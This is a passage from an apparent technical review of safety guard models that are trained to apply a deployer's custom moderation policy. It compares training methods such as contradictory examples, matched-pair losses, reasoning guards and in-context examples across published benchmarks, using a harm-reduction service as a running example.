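Part of the problem is that the task is hard for small models, since each prompt contains seven policies with exceptions. The shift score rises from 4.8 to 9.4 to 27.4 as Qwen2.5-VL grows from 7 to 32 to 72 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering also helps. It raised Qwen3.5 4B's score from 4.4 to 17.8, but increased the average time per item from under a tenth of a second to 20 seconds.

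A model could also score low because it fails to recognise what is in the image. If it doesn't notice the joint, it will pass the photograph under every policy, which looks the same as ignoring the policy. The benchmark can't separate the two failures, but training gives some indirect evidence. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 3,000 items with varied policies, and its average shift score rose from 4.8 to about 70. Three thousand examples seem unlikely to teach a model to recognise cannabis and licence plates for the first time. More likely, the model could already recognise most of what mattered, but its earlier training had never required it to connect that to the policy text.

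### Training on one policy and testing on five

Piao and colleagues tested how training on a single definition affects a guard. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images. In each pair, an image editor has removed the harmful detail from one image, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators labelled every image under the five policies described earlier, from the most permissive (L1) to the strictest (L5). The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. They report accuracy for L1, where no image is unsafe, and F1 for the other policies.

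| Fine-tuned on | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| L1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| L5 | 41% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The model trained on L1 labels every image "safe" regardless of the policy in the prompt. This is an extreme example of the predicted failure, but also a degenerate one, because every training label was "safe" and the model could match them all without using the policy or the images.

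The other rows show a weaker effect than the paper's conclusion that existing guards "cannot generalize across policy boundaries" suggests. Training on L5 raised F1 on L5 by 0.14 and lowered accuracy on L1 by seven points, but barely changed the other three scores. Training on L4 lowered F1 on L5 by 0.12. With about 120 images, differences of a few points could be chance. The untrained model also follows policies poorly. It flagged more than half of the images under L1, which permits all speech, and its F1 on L5 is below the 0.74 it would get by flagging everything.

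Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers when they are correct, changed the scores less than ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Piao and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation. However, reinforcement learning on L1 raised accuracy on L1 only from 47% to 50%, so the model kept its old behaviour partly because it learned very little.

The comparison with QwenGuard is more persuasive because both methods use the same training data. QwenGuard, which was trained by ordinary fine-tuning, averages 0.33 across the five policies, compared with 0.46 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL with no guard training. On general questions about images, QwenGuard averages 36%, while the other two score 57%. When QwenGuard was shown a street scene, asked how many cars were approaching and told to answer with one letter, it returned a safety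 assessment. A guard in that state will not follow a new policy because it no longer reliably follows any kind of instruction.

### What a matched-pair loss adds

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. The 3,000 items in the first stage use the 16 familiar policies, with the order and labels of the policies shuffled so that the model can't rely on their position. The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. Each pair shows one image twice, with a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it, and the loss includes the term

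pair loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(permit)])

Here *s* is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy, and *m* is a margin. If *m* is 2 and the scores are 3 and 0, the gap of 3 exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is *m* on every pair, whatever the score is.

When the team left the pair loss out of the second stage, the 7B model's average F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.59. They conclude that the pair loss, not the extra data, explains the improvement. But the model already had an F1 of 0.73 after the first stage, so the second stage raised it by only 0.04 with the pair loss and lowered it by 0.14 without it. Shift scores lead to a similar conclusion.

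| | Familiar policies | Held-out policies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B after stage one | 83.1 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| 7B after stage two | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |
| 3B after stage one | 76.2 | 52.2 | 64.2 |
| 3B after stage two | 79.0 | 50.5 | 64.8 |

Nearly all of the gain over the original models came from ordinary training on varied policies, as expected from the argument about the loss. The second stage improved the 7B model on held-out policies but made it somewhat worse on familiar ones, and the 3B model showed no similar improvement. Part of the 7B gain only recovered what shuffling had lost in the first stage, which scored 67.2 on held-out policies without shuffling. The team repeated the tests but doesn't report repeating the training, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

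The argument about the loss doesn't explain why the second stage made results worse without the pair term. A model that ignores the policy has an ordinary loss of at least 0.69 per item on matched pairs, so training strongly favored using the policy text even without that term.

### Where the trained guard still falls back on its old rule

PolicyShiftGuard 7B is right on 86% of items with policies it was trained on and 70% of items with held-out policies. Gemini 3 Flash scores 70% on the first set and 78% on the second, so the held-out items aren't inherently harder. The trained guard seems to have learned partly to read policies and partly to recognise the ones from its training.

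The clearest case is privacy. Every privacy policy in PolicyShiftGuard 7B's training data blocks images because they contain something, such as an identity card, a phone number or a face. The held-out privacy policy, for a bank's identity checks, instead blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or a bank card. PolicyShiftGuard 7B is right on 91% of the familiar privacy items and 15% of the reversed ones. GPT-5.4 gets 51% of the reversed items right. Gemini 3 Flash gets 92%, so the policy is clear enough to follow.

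The guard's shift score of 70.4 on held-out policies hardly reflects this failure, presumably because each pair needs two policies that disagree, and that half of the benchmark has only one privacy policy. A good average could therefore mislead a deployer whose policy reverses a common rule, as the harm-reduction service's policy does for dosage questions.

### The same test on text

The first matched tests changed the text being classified. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) recounts that in 2020 Kaushik and colleagues revised documents just enough to reverse their labels, and classifiers trained on the originals failed on the revised versions. The labeling rule stayed the same throughout. To test whether a guard uses its policy, researchers have to change the policy and keep the document fixed.

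Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that break one or more rules in a list and deleted only the broken rules, so that the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". They tested Qwen3 4B, a small general model, with and without reasoning, and DynaGuard 8B, a policy-conditioned guard.

| Model | F1 with all rules | Correctly "safe" after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.27 | 64% |
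| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 0.55 | 82% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 0.57 | 36% |

Qwen3's 64% is hard to interpret because the model seldom flags anything, and always answering "safe" would score well on this test. The comparison between DynaGuard and Qwen3 with reasoning is fairer because the two detect violations about equally well. DynaGuard kept its "unsafe" verdict in most cases even though the conversation no longer broke any rule in the prompt.

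When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules from the prompt, DynaGuard and the other models called almost everything safe, so DynaGuard doesn't ignore the prompt altogether. Its verdicts apparently depend more on whether a policy is present and how bad the conversation looks than on what the rules say. One would expect this shortcut if the rules vary in training but the conversation alone usually reveals the label. Li and colleagues suggest that guard training eroded the ability to read policies, but they didn't run the test on an 8B model without guard training, so they can't tell whether the weakness was already there.

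Larger general models respond more readily to a change of policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* gave four of them the same records of AI agents' behaviour under a strict policy and a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. This is only limited evidence that the models read the policy carefully, because the lenient policy is softer throughout, with phrases such as "clear and significant violations" in place of "any violation". A model could respond to the general tone by flagging fewer records, without applying any particular clause.

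*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply particular clauses, using three policies written for each of 1,000 conversations. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions that can excuse a violation and conditions that can create one. The third has the same structure as the second but replaces familiar ideas of harm with invented concepts defined in the text. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

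| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54% | 35% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 48% | 52% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, whole policy | 39% | 2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 47% | 42% | 8% |

The guard does much worse on exceptions mostly because it loses track of a long policy. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and gave it only the relevant clauses, it did almost as well with exceptions as without them. The same help made little difference for either model on the invented concepts. Policies with unfamiliar terms may simply be harder to understand, but the size of the drop suggests that even strong models rely on their existing notion of harm when applying a written rule. The harm-reduction service's policy uses everyday words, so its main difficulty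 is likely to be exceptions, such as a dosage question from someone who has been drinking. The service could ask the guard about each rule separately and include that rule's exceptions, which would take one call per rule.

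## How are guards trained to follow whatever policy they are given?

Developers train a guard to use its policy by showing it the same content under different policies with opposite labels, so that it can't predict the label from the message alone. For example, the question "how much is a safe dose?" might be labeled "unsafe" under a policy that forbids dosage advice and "safe" under one that allows it. For images, Song and colleagues used matched pairs to put the same idea directly into the loss.

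The guard also has to learn which changes don't matter. *AdaGuard* (2026), which deals with records of AI agents' behaviour, combines several kinds of edit.

| Edit | Example | Effect on the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy, keep the record | Add an exception or move a threshold | Can flip it |
| Change the record, keep the policy | The agent refuses an action instead of carrying it out | Can flip it |
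| Change only how the policy is presented | Reorder the rules, or add relevant rules that the agent didn't break | None |

Its 10,939 training examples have policies with 1 to 100 rules. Without the edits in the last row, a guard might learn that a long policy, or a rule in a certain position, usually means a violation.

### Contradictory examples in CoPE

CoPE is a 9-billion-parameter guard from the company Zentropi. It reads a policy and a text and answers with a single token, 0 or 1. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call their method contradictory example training.

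1. The team wrote a "seed" policy of medium strictness for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. Each policy defines the harm, lists what breaks the rule, lists exceptions and gives borderline examples.
2. They turned each seed into four more policies, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. They also reworded each one, so that no two shared the same phrasing.
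3. In some areas, they made three to five small variants of each of these five policies. A variant might drop one group from the list of protected groups and leave every other word unchanged. This gave roughly 15 to 25 policies per area.
4. They labelled the same texts under each policy, using a tool built on GPT-4 and human review of disputed cases. The training set consists of triples of policy, text and label.
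5. They kept some policies and some texts out of training and tested the guard on those.

The strictness levels alone would leave a shortcut open. A guard could estimate how severe a text is and how tolerant the policy is, and flag the text whenever severity exceeds tolerance. It would never have to read a particular clause. The small variants rule this out. Suppose policy 1 protects only group A and policy 2 protects only group B. Let *s* be the severity of an insult to each group, and *t* the tolerance of each policy. The guard would then need

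*s*(A) > *t*₁ ≥ *s*(B) under policy 1, and *s*(B) > *t*₂ ≥ *s*(A) under policy 2

These can't both hold, since the first makes *s*(A) larger than *s*(B) and the second makes it smaller. The harm-reduction service's new definition also reverses an order, so a guard that had learned only to be more or less strict could not follow it.

The F1 scores, averaged over the policies in each area, were as follows. Dashes mark areas that a guard's own categories don't cover.

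| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.50 | – | 0.52 |

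CoPE leads Llama Guard 3 by 17 points on the internal hate-speech data but by only one point on Ethos, a public dataset that Chakrabarti and Willner's team did not help make. The team takes CoPE's Ethos score as a sign that the model generalises to policies it hasn't seen. But Llama Guard 3 did almost as well without adapting to a new policy, so the definition behind Ethos is probably close to the one most guards already have. Although Ethos is a fair test of accuracy on outside text, it is therefore a poor test of whether a guard can change its definition.

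The internal data do test that, but under easier conditions, because the held-out policies are closely related to the training policies and their labels came from the same process. The score of 0.91 measures how well CoPE handles a new variant of a familiar policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that training on both extremes prepares the guard for any policy in between, which seems plausible. It is less clear how the guard would handle a rule outside that range, such as one about dosage advice.

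The team also left out any rule that depends on whether a claim is true or what the author intended. A rule against "false cures" depends on truth, so the service could instead forbid posts that offer any product as a cure for addiction, whether or not it works. A guard can check that from the text alone. CoPE's training also required policies that people apply consistently, with an F1 agreement of at least 0.9. All the training and testing was in English.

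### Yes-or-no questions in Shieldstral

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) expresses the policy as a yes-or-no question. Its guard, a 3-billion-parameter model built on a Mistral model, receives an instruction about the setting and how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to judge. The score is the probability of "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. The guard writes no reasoning, but a deployer can still adjust the score threshold.

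Each question names its category, so the team can combine datasets whose category lists don't match. The training set has 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million texts from public datasets, 4.4 million generated texts, and 4.5 million items with images. For contrast, the team pairs a text that breaks one rule with a question about that rule, answered "yes", and with questions about rules it doesn't break, answered "no". An insult to one group also appears with questions about other groups.

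The generated texts train the guard to distinguish similar categories. A language model rewrites a harmless text so that it fits one category but not a closely related one, then writes a question about each. For the harm-reduction service, the equivalent would be a post that sells pills, paired with "Does this offer drugs for sale?" and "Does this promote a cure for addiction?". The post looks equally harmful whichever question is asked, so its general harmfulness doesn't help the guard choose between "yes" and "no".

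For the test, Calvi's team wrote a separate list of 52 narrow categories with different names and boundaries. Each question is paired with texts that match it and texts from a neighbouring category that are harmful in another way. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 0.913. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, a larger OpenAI guard that reasons before it answers, reached 0.941 when given a written policy for each category.

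On a similar validation set, the untrained model never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the items were violations. Flagging every item would therefore give an F1 of 0.77, which is a baseline for these scores. The published precision, recall and accuracy also let readers estimate how often each version wrongly flagged a text from another category.

| Training | Violations caught | Other texts flagged | F1 |
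|---|---|---|---|
| None, flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.77 |
| Public datasets | 46% | about 9% | 0.61 |
| Public datasets and generated texts | 95% | about 50% | 0.84 |
| Weighted average of models | 86% | about 13% | 0.89 |

Calvi and colleagues credit the generated texts with a gain of 23 points. Much of that gain came from flagging content more often, which a lower threshold would also have done. The clearest improvement came from the last step, when they averaged the weights of the two trained models with those of a general instruction-following model, which contributed a tenth. The averaged model kept most of the recall and removed about three quarters of the false alarms. Part of this improvement may come from restoring instruction-following ability that guard training had weakened, since adding the same tenth to the model trained only on public data also raised its F1, from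 0.61 to 0.65.

Shieldstral's instructions mention strictness, but each public dataset seems to use only one level, such as strict for jailbreaks and lenient for the quality of replies. The guard would then rarely be trained on the same text with opposite labels under strict and lenient instructions. By the argument about the training loss, training would do little to teach it what "strict" means, so a deployer can't count on that word to change how strictly the guard classifies text.

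### Many policies without contradictions

A guard can be trained on thousands of policies and still ignore most of the policy text. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a training set far more varied than CoPE's. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Many of the rules, such as "Do not give discounts", are not about safety in the usual sense. Language models then wrote a conversation for each policy, and GPT-4o checked it against one rule at a time, because models judge single rules more reliably than long lists. A conversation counts as a violation if it breaks any rule. When people rechecked 743 of the harder training examples, they agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

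The test set, DynaBench, has 543 hand-designed examples with rules that don't occur in training. Some of its policies explicitly allow content that a typical guard would block, such as anatomical terms in a medical service. DynaGuard 8B scored an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.21 for WildGuard and 0.13 for Llama Guard 3. The fixed-taxonomy guards were unlikely to do well because nothing in their training resembles a rule about discounts. Experiments on a single base model, Qwen3 4B, are more informative than this comparison.

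| Training of Qwen3 4B | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on WildGuard's test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Four public safety datasets | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| DynaBench training set, verdicts only | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| DynaBench training set, with reasoning | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Both sources, twice as many examples | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Training on conventional safety data nearly doubled the score on WildGuard's test but hardly helped with new rules. Training on varied policies helped mainly with new rules, and somewhat on WildGuard's test, which the policies weren't designed for. Teaching the model to reason added 15 points on WildGuard's test and made no difference on DynaBench. Some of those points may come from reinforcement learning, which the verdicts-only version didn't get.

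Hoover and colleagues wrote different conversations for different policies, so their guard, DynaGuard, was seldom trained on the same conversation under two policies that call for different verdicts. In many of the conversations, a user tries to talk the assistant into breaking a rule, which can let the guard guess the verdict without using the policy. This may be why DynaGuard usually kept its "unsafe" verdict when Li and colleagues deleted the broken rules from its prompt, although it handles unfamiliar rules well on DynaBench.

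Nandwana and colleagues introduced variety in a different way when they trained Roblox Guard. They used 384,233 examples and kept each public dataset's own categories and definitions, whereas most developers would convert them all to a single list. They also varied the order in which the guard had to give its reasoning, label and category. This training covered several definitions of harm, but each definition was paired with its own set of texts. A guard that can recognise a BeaverTails conversation by its style can therefore apply the BeaverTails rule without using the written definition.

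The results fit this suspicion. On Roblox's own test, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.66 with no training on Roblox's policy, far above what Roblox Guard managed without examples generated from that policy. Removing those examples also shrinks the training set by 45%, but the guard's scores on most public benchmarks fell by only a few points. The paper describes the full guard as accurate on Roblox's test "without requiring any task-specific tuning". That seems inconsistent with its own ablation, because generating 174,000 examples from a policy and training on them is task-specific tuning. This may well be an effective way to retarget a guard, but it isn't evidence that the guard can follow a policy it wasn't trained on.

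### Guards that reason before the verdict

A guard can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The verdict then depends on that reasoning, which refers to the policy's clauses if training goes well. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at Nvidia tested how much this helps. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the conversations from WildGuardMix with the list of harm categories and the correct labels, and had it explain each label. They filtered out explanations that were repetitive or revealed that the model had been given the label, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation followed by a verdict.

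The guards were tested on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail, which is unrelated to DynaGuard, has rules on financial advice, tax advice, prompt injection and general safety. CoSA describes settings where ordinary safety rules don't apply, such as a game that permits slurs or a film project that needs graphic descriptions.

| Guard | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.604 | 0.755 | 0.688 |
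| Llama 3.1 8B, no guard training | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on verdicts only | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning, 500 examples | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning, full set | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |

Reasoning accounts for only about three points of the gap between WildGuard's score of 0.688 and the 0.878 reached by the guard trained to reason. WildGuard's prompt has no place for a policy, so it was tested without the rules it was supposed to apply. Llama 3.1 8B, with the policy in its prompt, scored 0.788 without any guard training, and training it on verdicts alone raised its score to 0.845.

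Those three points come almost entirely from CoSA, whose rules can contradict the training categories. Ordinary training produced no gain there, and reasoning added six points. On DynaGuardrail, whose rules overlap with those categories, ordinary training produced nearly the whole gain. So reasoning seems to help most where a deployer's policy departs from the old definition. The effect may depend on the model, however, since Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.834 with reasoning and 0.831 without.

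The 500 examples came from WildGuardMix and none came from the policies in the test, so Sreedhar and colleagues found that a guard can apply a new policy reasonably well with no labels from that policy. They didn't test how well a guard would do with 500 labels from a deployer's own policy. Each example also included an explanation, averaging about 300 tokens, which carried far more information than a label. Training went through the examples 50 times. In another experiment, apparently with the usual five passes, models trained on 500 examples averaged 0.75 on standard safety tests, compared with 0.83 for the model in the table.

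Training on data in which the rules vary also helped. The team added 1,080 dialogues to a set of 5,000 safety examples. Each dialogue included instructions about which topics the assistant may discuss. The average score on custom policies rose from 0.871 to 0.893, and the CoSA score rose from 0.862 to 0.909. The CoSA gain was nearly as large as the gain from reasoning.

Reasoning raised the average time per item by 171%, or by 35% when the guard wrote only one sentence. The one-sentence version averaged 0.854 on the custom policies. A deployer whose policy is stable and close to the old definition would probably not find full reasoning worth the delay.

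### OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight guards that reason from a supplied policy, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company trained this tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its judgement under a policy matched that of human experts. The reward depends only on the verdict, so the model has to find its own reasoning from the policy to the right label.

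The main test gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model gets the label right under every one of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports these results:

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 46.3% |
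| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 43.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, no guard training | 32.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, no guard training | 32.1% |

A score of 46% for getting every policy right on an item can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If mistakes were independent, it would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies per item, or about 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each item has, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting an error rate. Guard training added 11 to 14 points, and model size made little difference, with the 20B guard scoring within three points of the 120B one. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's older moderation dataset, where each item has one fixed label, guard training added only about two to four points. A larger gain on the multi-policy test is to be expected if guard training teaches models to apply a policy,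 though OpenAI's internal test may also resemble its training tasks.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a guard that reasons directly from the policy, so it suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. It also says that running the guards on all of a platform's content is slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to find content in a sensitive area and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Even so, it reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

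The written reasoning can also contain invented rules that are in neither OpenAI's standard policies nor the policy supplied. A moderator at the harm-reduction service should therefore check that the clause cited for a blocked message exists, even if the explanation is convincing.

### When the first answer gets in the way

A guard that gives its verdict before its explanation may use the explanation to justify an answer based on its old rule. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a family of guards for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports this problem after ordinary training. Its guard gives a quick "safe" or "unsafe", marks each rule in turn as broken, not broken or not applicable, and then gives a final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and leaves the first token, the quick verdict, out of the update so that the later reasoning can overturn that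 verdict.

In the training data, the same item can have opposite labels under different rules. To create these examples, the team takes a labelled item, edits a rule, and relabels the item under the new rule. An edit might widen the rule, add an exemption, or require evidence of intent. Some edits make an unsafe item safe or a safe item unsafe. The team also includes edits that leave the label unchanged, so that the guard doesn't learn to change its verdict whenever a rule changes.

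Changed rules are still difficult for SingGuard. Its average accuracy on them was 74%, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model of the same size. Half of the 2,000 such items in the benchmark's own set are unsafe, so guessing would give 50%. The 8B SingGuard averages an F1 of 0.87 on nine ordinary benchmarks for text prompts, where labels are fixed. Training on millions of samples, more than a million of them with written reasoning, narrowed the gap between following familiar rules and following changed ones but did not close it.

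SingGuard also has a hybrid mode that saves time by stopping after the first token if the guard is confident enough. Confidence is the probability of the chosen word divided by the total probability of "safe" and "unsafe". This works well for clear cases under a familiar policy. It could fail for a deployer who has reversed a common rule, because the guard may be most confident where it learned the old rule most strongly. For example, if it confidently labels a dosage question "unsafe", it stops before checking the deployer's policy. Such a deployer would be safer using the slow mode for the affected topics.

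### Clean categories and real policies

Many of these tests may be too tidy to predict how a guard will behave under a real policy. The clearest example is Shieldstral's test, which required every text to fit exactly one category and categories to differ by type of harm, never by severity. A language model wrote the texts, and another discarded those whose labels it didn't confirm, which probably removed many of the ambiguous ones. Real policies have overlapping rules, degrees of severity and exceptions, and users write messages that don't fit neatly under any rule.

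The results for GPT-OSS-Safeguard support the objection.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral's unfamiliar categories | 20B | F1 of 0.94 |
| OpenAI's older moderation dataset | 20B | F1 of 0.83 |
| ToxicChat | 20B | F1 of 0.80 |
| OpenAI's internal policies, all labels correct | 20B | 44% |
| SafePyramid, rules with exceptions, exact list of broken rules | 120B | 2% |

The fall from 0.94 to 2% greatly exaggerates the loss of skill, because the last two measures are much harsher than F1 and the 120B model did far better on SafePyramid when researchers asked about one rule at a time. But the 0.94 score clearly depends on a task where the model only has to identify which of several distinct harms a text contains.

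Developers have a reasonable argument for training guards on clear policies. If a policy is vague, a model can get the label right by guessing what most people would find offensive, without learning to read the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues insist on clear policies for this reason. The argument doesn't apply to testing, because a deployer wants to know how the guard handles the deployer's own policy, even if that policy is vague.

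The gains also appear on less tidy tests. DynaBench's rules are handwritten and new to the guard, and its policies sometimes allow what guards usually forbid, yet training on varied policies raised Qwen3 4B's F1 there from 0.27 to about 0.75. CoSA's policies contradict the training categories, and reasoning helped most on those. The objection therefore applies mainly to the size of the scores, since an F1 above 0.9 on separate categories is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

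Such tests partly predict how well a guard would work for the harm-reduction service. Dosage questions, sales posts and offers of cures are different kinds of message, so a guard that can tell neighbouring categories apart should classify most of them correctly. The tests are a poor guide to how it would handle a post that mixes categories, such as sound dosage advice followed by a seller's phone number.

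## What is the best use of a small number of labels?

Even a guard that reads the deployer's policy gets some messages wrong. A small service might be able to label 20 to 500 messages under its new definition. The service could add them to the guard's prompt as examples, use them to find and repair unclear sentences in the policy, or train the guard on them with a light update to its weights. No experiment seems to have tested all three with the same labels, so the evidence for each comes from separate studies.

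### Policy text or past decisions

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares examples with written rules on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from Bluesky.

| 1,000 posts of each kind | How the researchers chose them | Broke the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Bluesky's moderation service had labelled them | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled, but most similar to the moderated posts | 34.6% |
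| Safe | Published by verified organisations, such as news media | 0% |

The team gave general models one of two kinds of guidance. One was the full 3,014-word policy, which contains short definitions of each violation, the reasons behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. The other kept the short definitions but replaced the rest with about 100 past decisions, made up of ten posts for each of nine kinds of violation and ten safe posts. These are the F1 scores on random posts, with the best method of choosing examples.

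| Model | Full policy | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22. Only about 25 of the random posts broke the policy, so the difference between Gemini's two scores amounts to roughly one false alarm. Gemma's behavior changed more than its two scores did, because with examples it caught 92% of violations instead of 67%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. Several other open-weight models, including the Qwen models, did worse with examples.

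The two methods differ more clearly in cost. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost $41 with the policy and $113 with examples, while GPT-5.6 cost $63 with the policy and $2,001 with examples. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with examples. Google's filters also blocked 11.4% of Gemini's example-based requests on the moderated posts, compared with at most 0.7% of requests that contained only policy text. Much of the extra cost came from the images in the example posts. Examples would add less to the cost of a text-only service, since 100 messages of 30 words each are about as long as Bluesky's policy.

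The experiment probably understates how much good examples help. Its labels came from Bluesky's moderation service, and the researchers judged 16% of the moderated posts safe, so some examples were presumably mislabeled. The researchers also never combined examples with the full policy, although *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) presents that combination as the enhanced form of a moderation prompt. The near-tie shows that 100 decisions can work about as well as roughly 2,800 words of reasons and rules, but the experiment didn't test what examples would add to those rules.

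Written rules may have a clearer advantage for small models. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a language model searched the web for information on each area of harm and drafted a policy. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, two small models reached a higher F1 with these drafts than with short definitions or a few examples.

### Why the most similar examples did worst

ModerationBench tested whether the best examples are those most similar to the message under review. It measured similarity using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two posts have similar content. Averaged over ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts depended heavily on how the examples were chosen.

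| Examples in the prompt | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Typical of each violation | 13.6% |
| Chosen at random | 17.2% |
| Most similar to the post under review | 28.7% |

Much of the increase came from harmless posts that models called "rude", which rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. The researchers suspect that the models matched superficial features of the wording or images. The safe examples may have made this worse, because they all came from verified organisations. A harmless post with some swearing would have appeared in the prompt beside ten rude posts and no similar safe ones.

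The harm-reduction service could avoid this by choosing examples in pairs, such as an advertisement claiming that a root cures addiction and a question about whether the root works. The typical examples in ModerationBench are harder to imitate, because the team found them by averaging a large archive of labelled posts. A service with 100 labels has no such archive, so the result for random examples better indicates what it would get without careful selection.

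Retrieving similar examples can work in other settings. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes using retrieved examples, together with added reasoning, to enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days. Advertisers may repeat a banned pitch in nearly the same words, which would make similarity a better clue than it is for rudeness.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) let the retrieved examples decide the label. Their system, CaseLaw, finds the 16 past cases most similar to a post from the platform Xiaohongshu. Each case votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post exceeds a threshold set for that case. When a policy change altered the correct label of 20% of posts, the team updated the labels in the library, and average precision over four risk levels fell only from 85% to 83%. The precision of a model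 whose prompt still contained cases with their old labels fell from 65% to 54%. Examples with old labels can therefore keep a guard applying the old definition after the deployer changes the policy.

But CaseLaw needs far more than a few hundred labels. Its library holds 40,000 cases, so a policy change of that size means revising roughly 8,000 labels. It also relies on a model that its designers first trained on 100,000 annotated posts to extract the relevant evidence, although they call CaseLaw training-free. Without this extraction, comparing embeddings of the raw posts gave a precision of only about 67% on a balanced test of safe and unsafe posts.

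### How guards did on the same posts

ModerationBench also tested two guards, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral. The table gives their results on random posts, with a general model from the same family for comparison.

| Model and policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
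| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Bluesky's | 9.7% | 22% | 88% | 0.35 |

Llama Guard improves when given the right policy, so the policy text has some effect on its output. But it still flags more posts than Llama 4 and catches far fewer violations.

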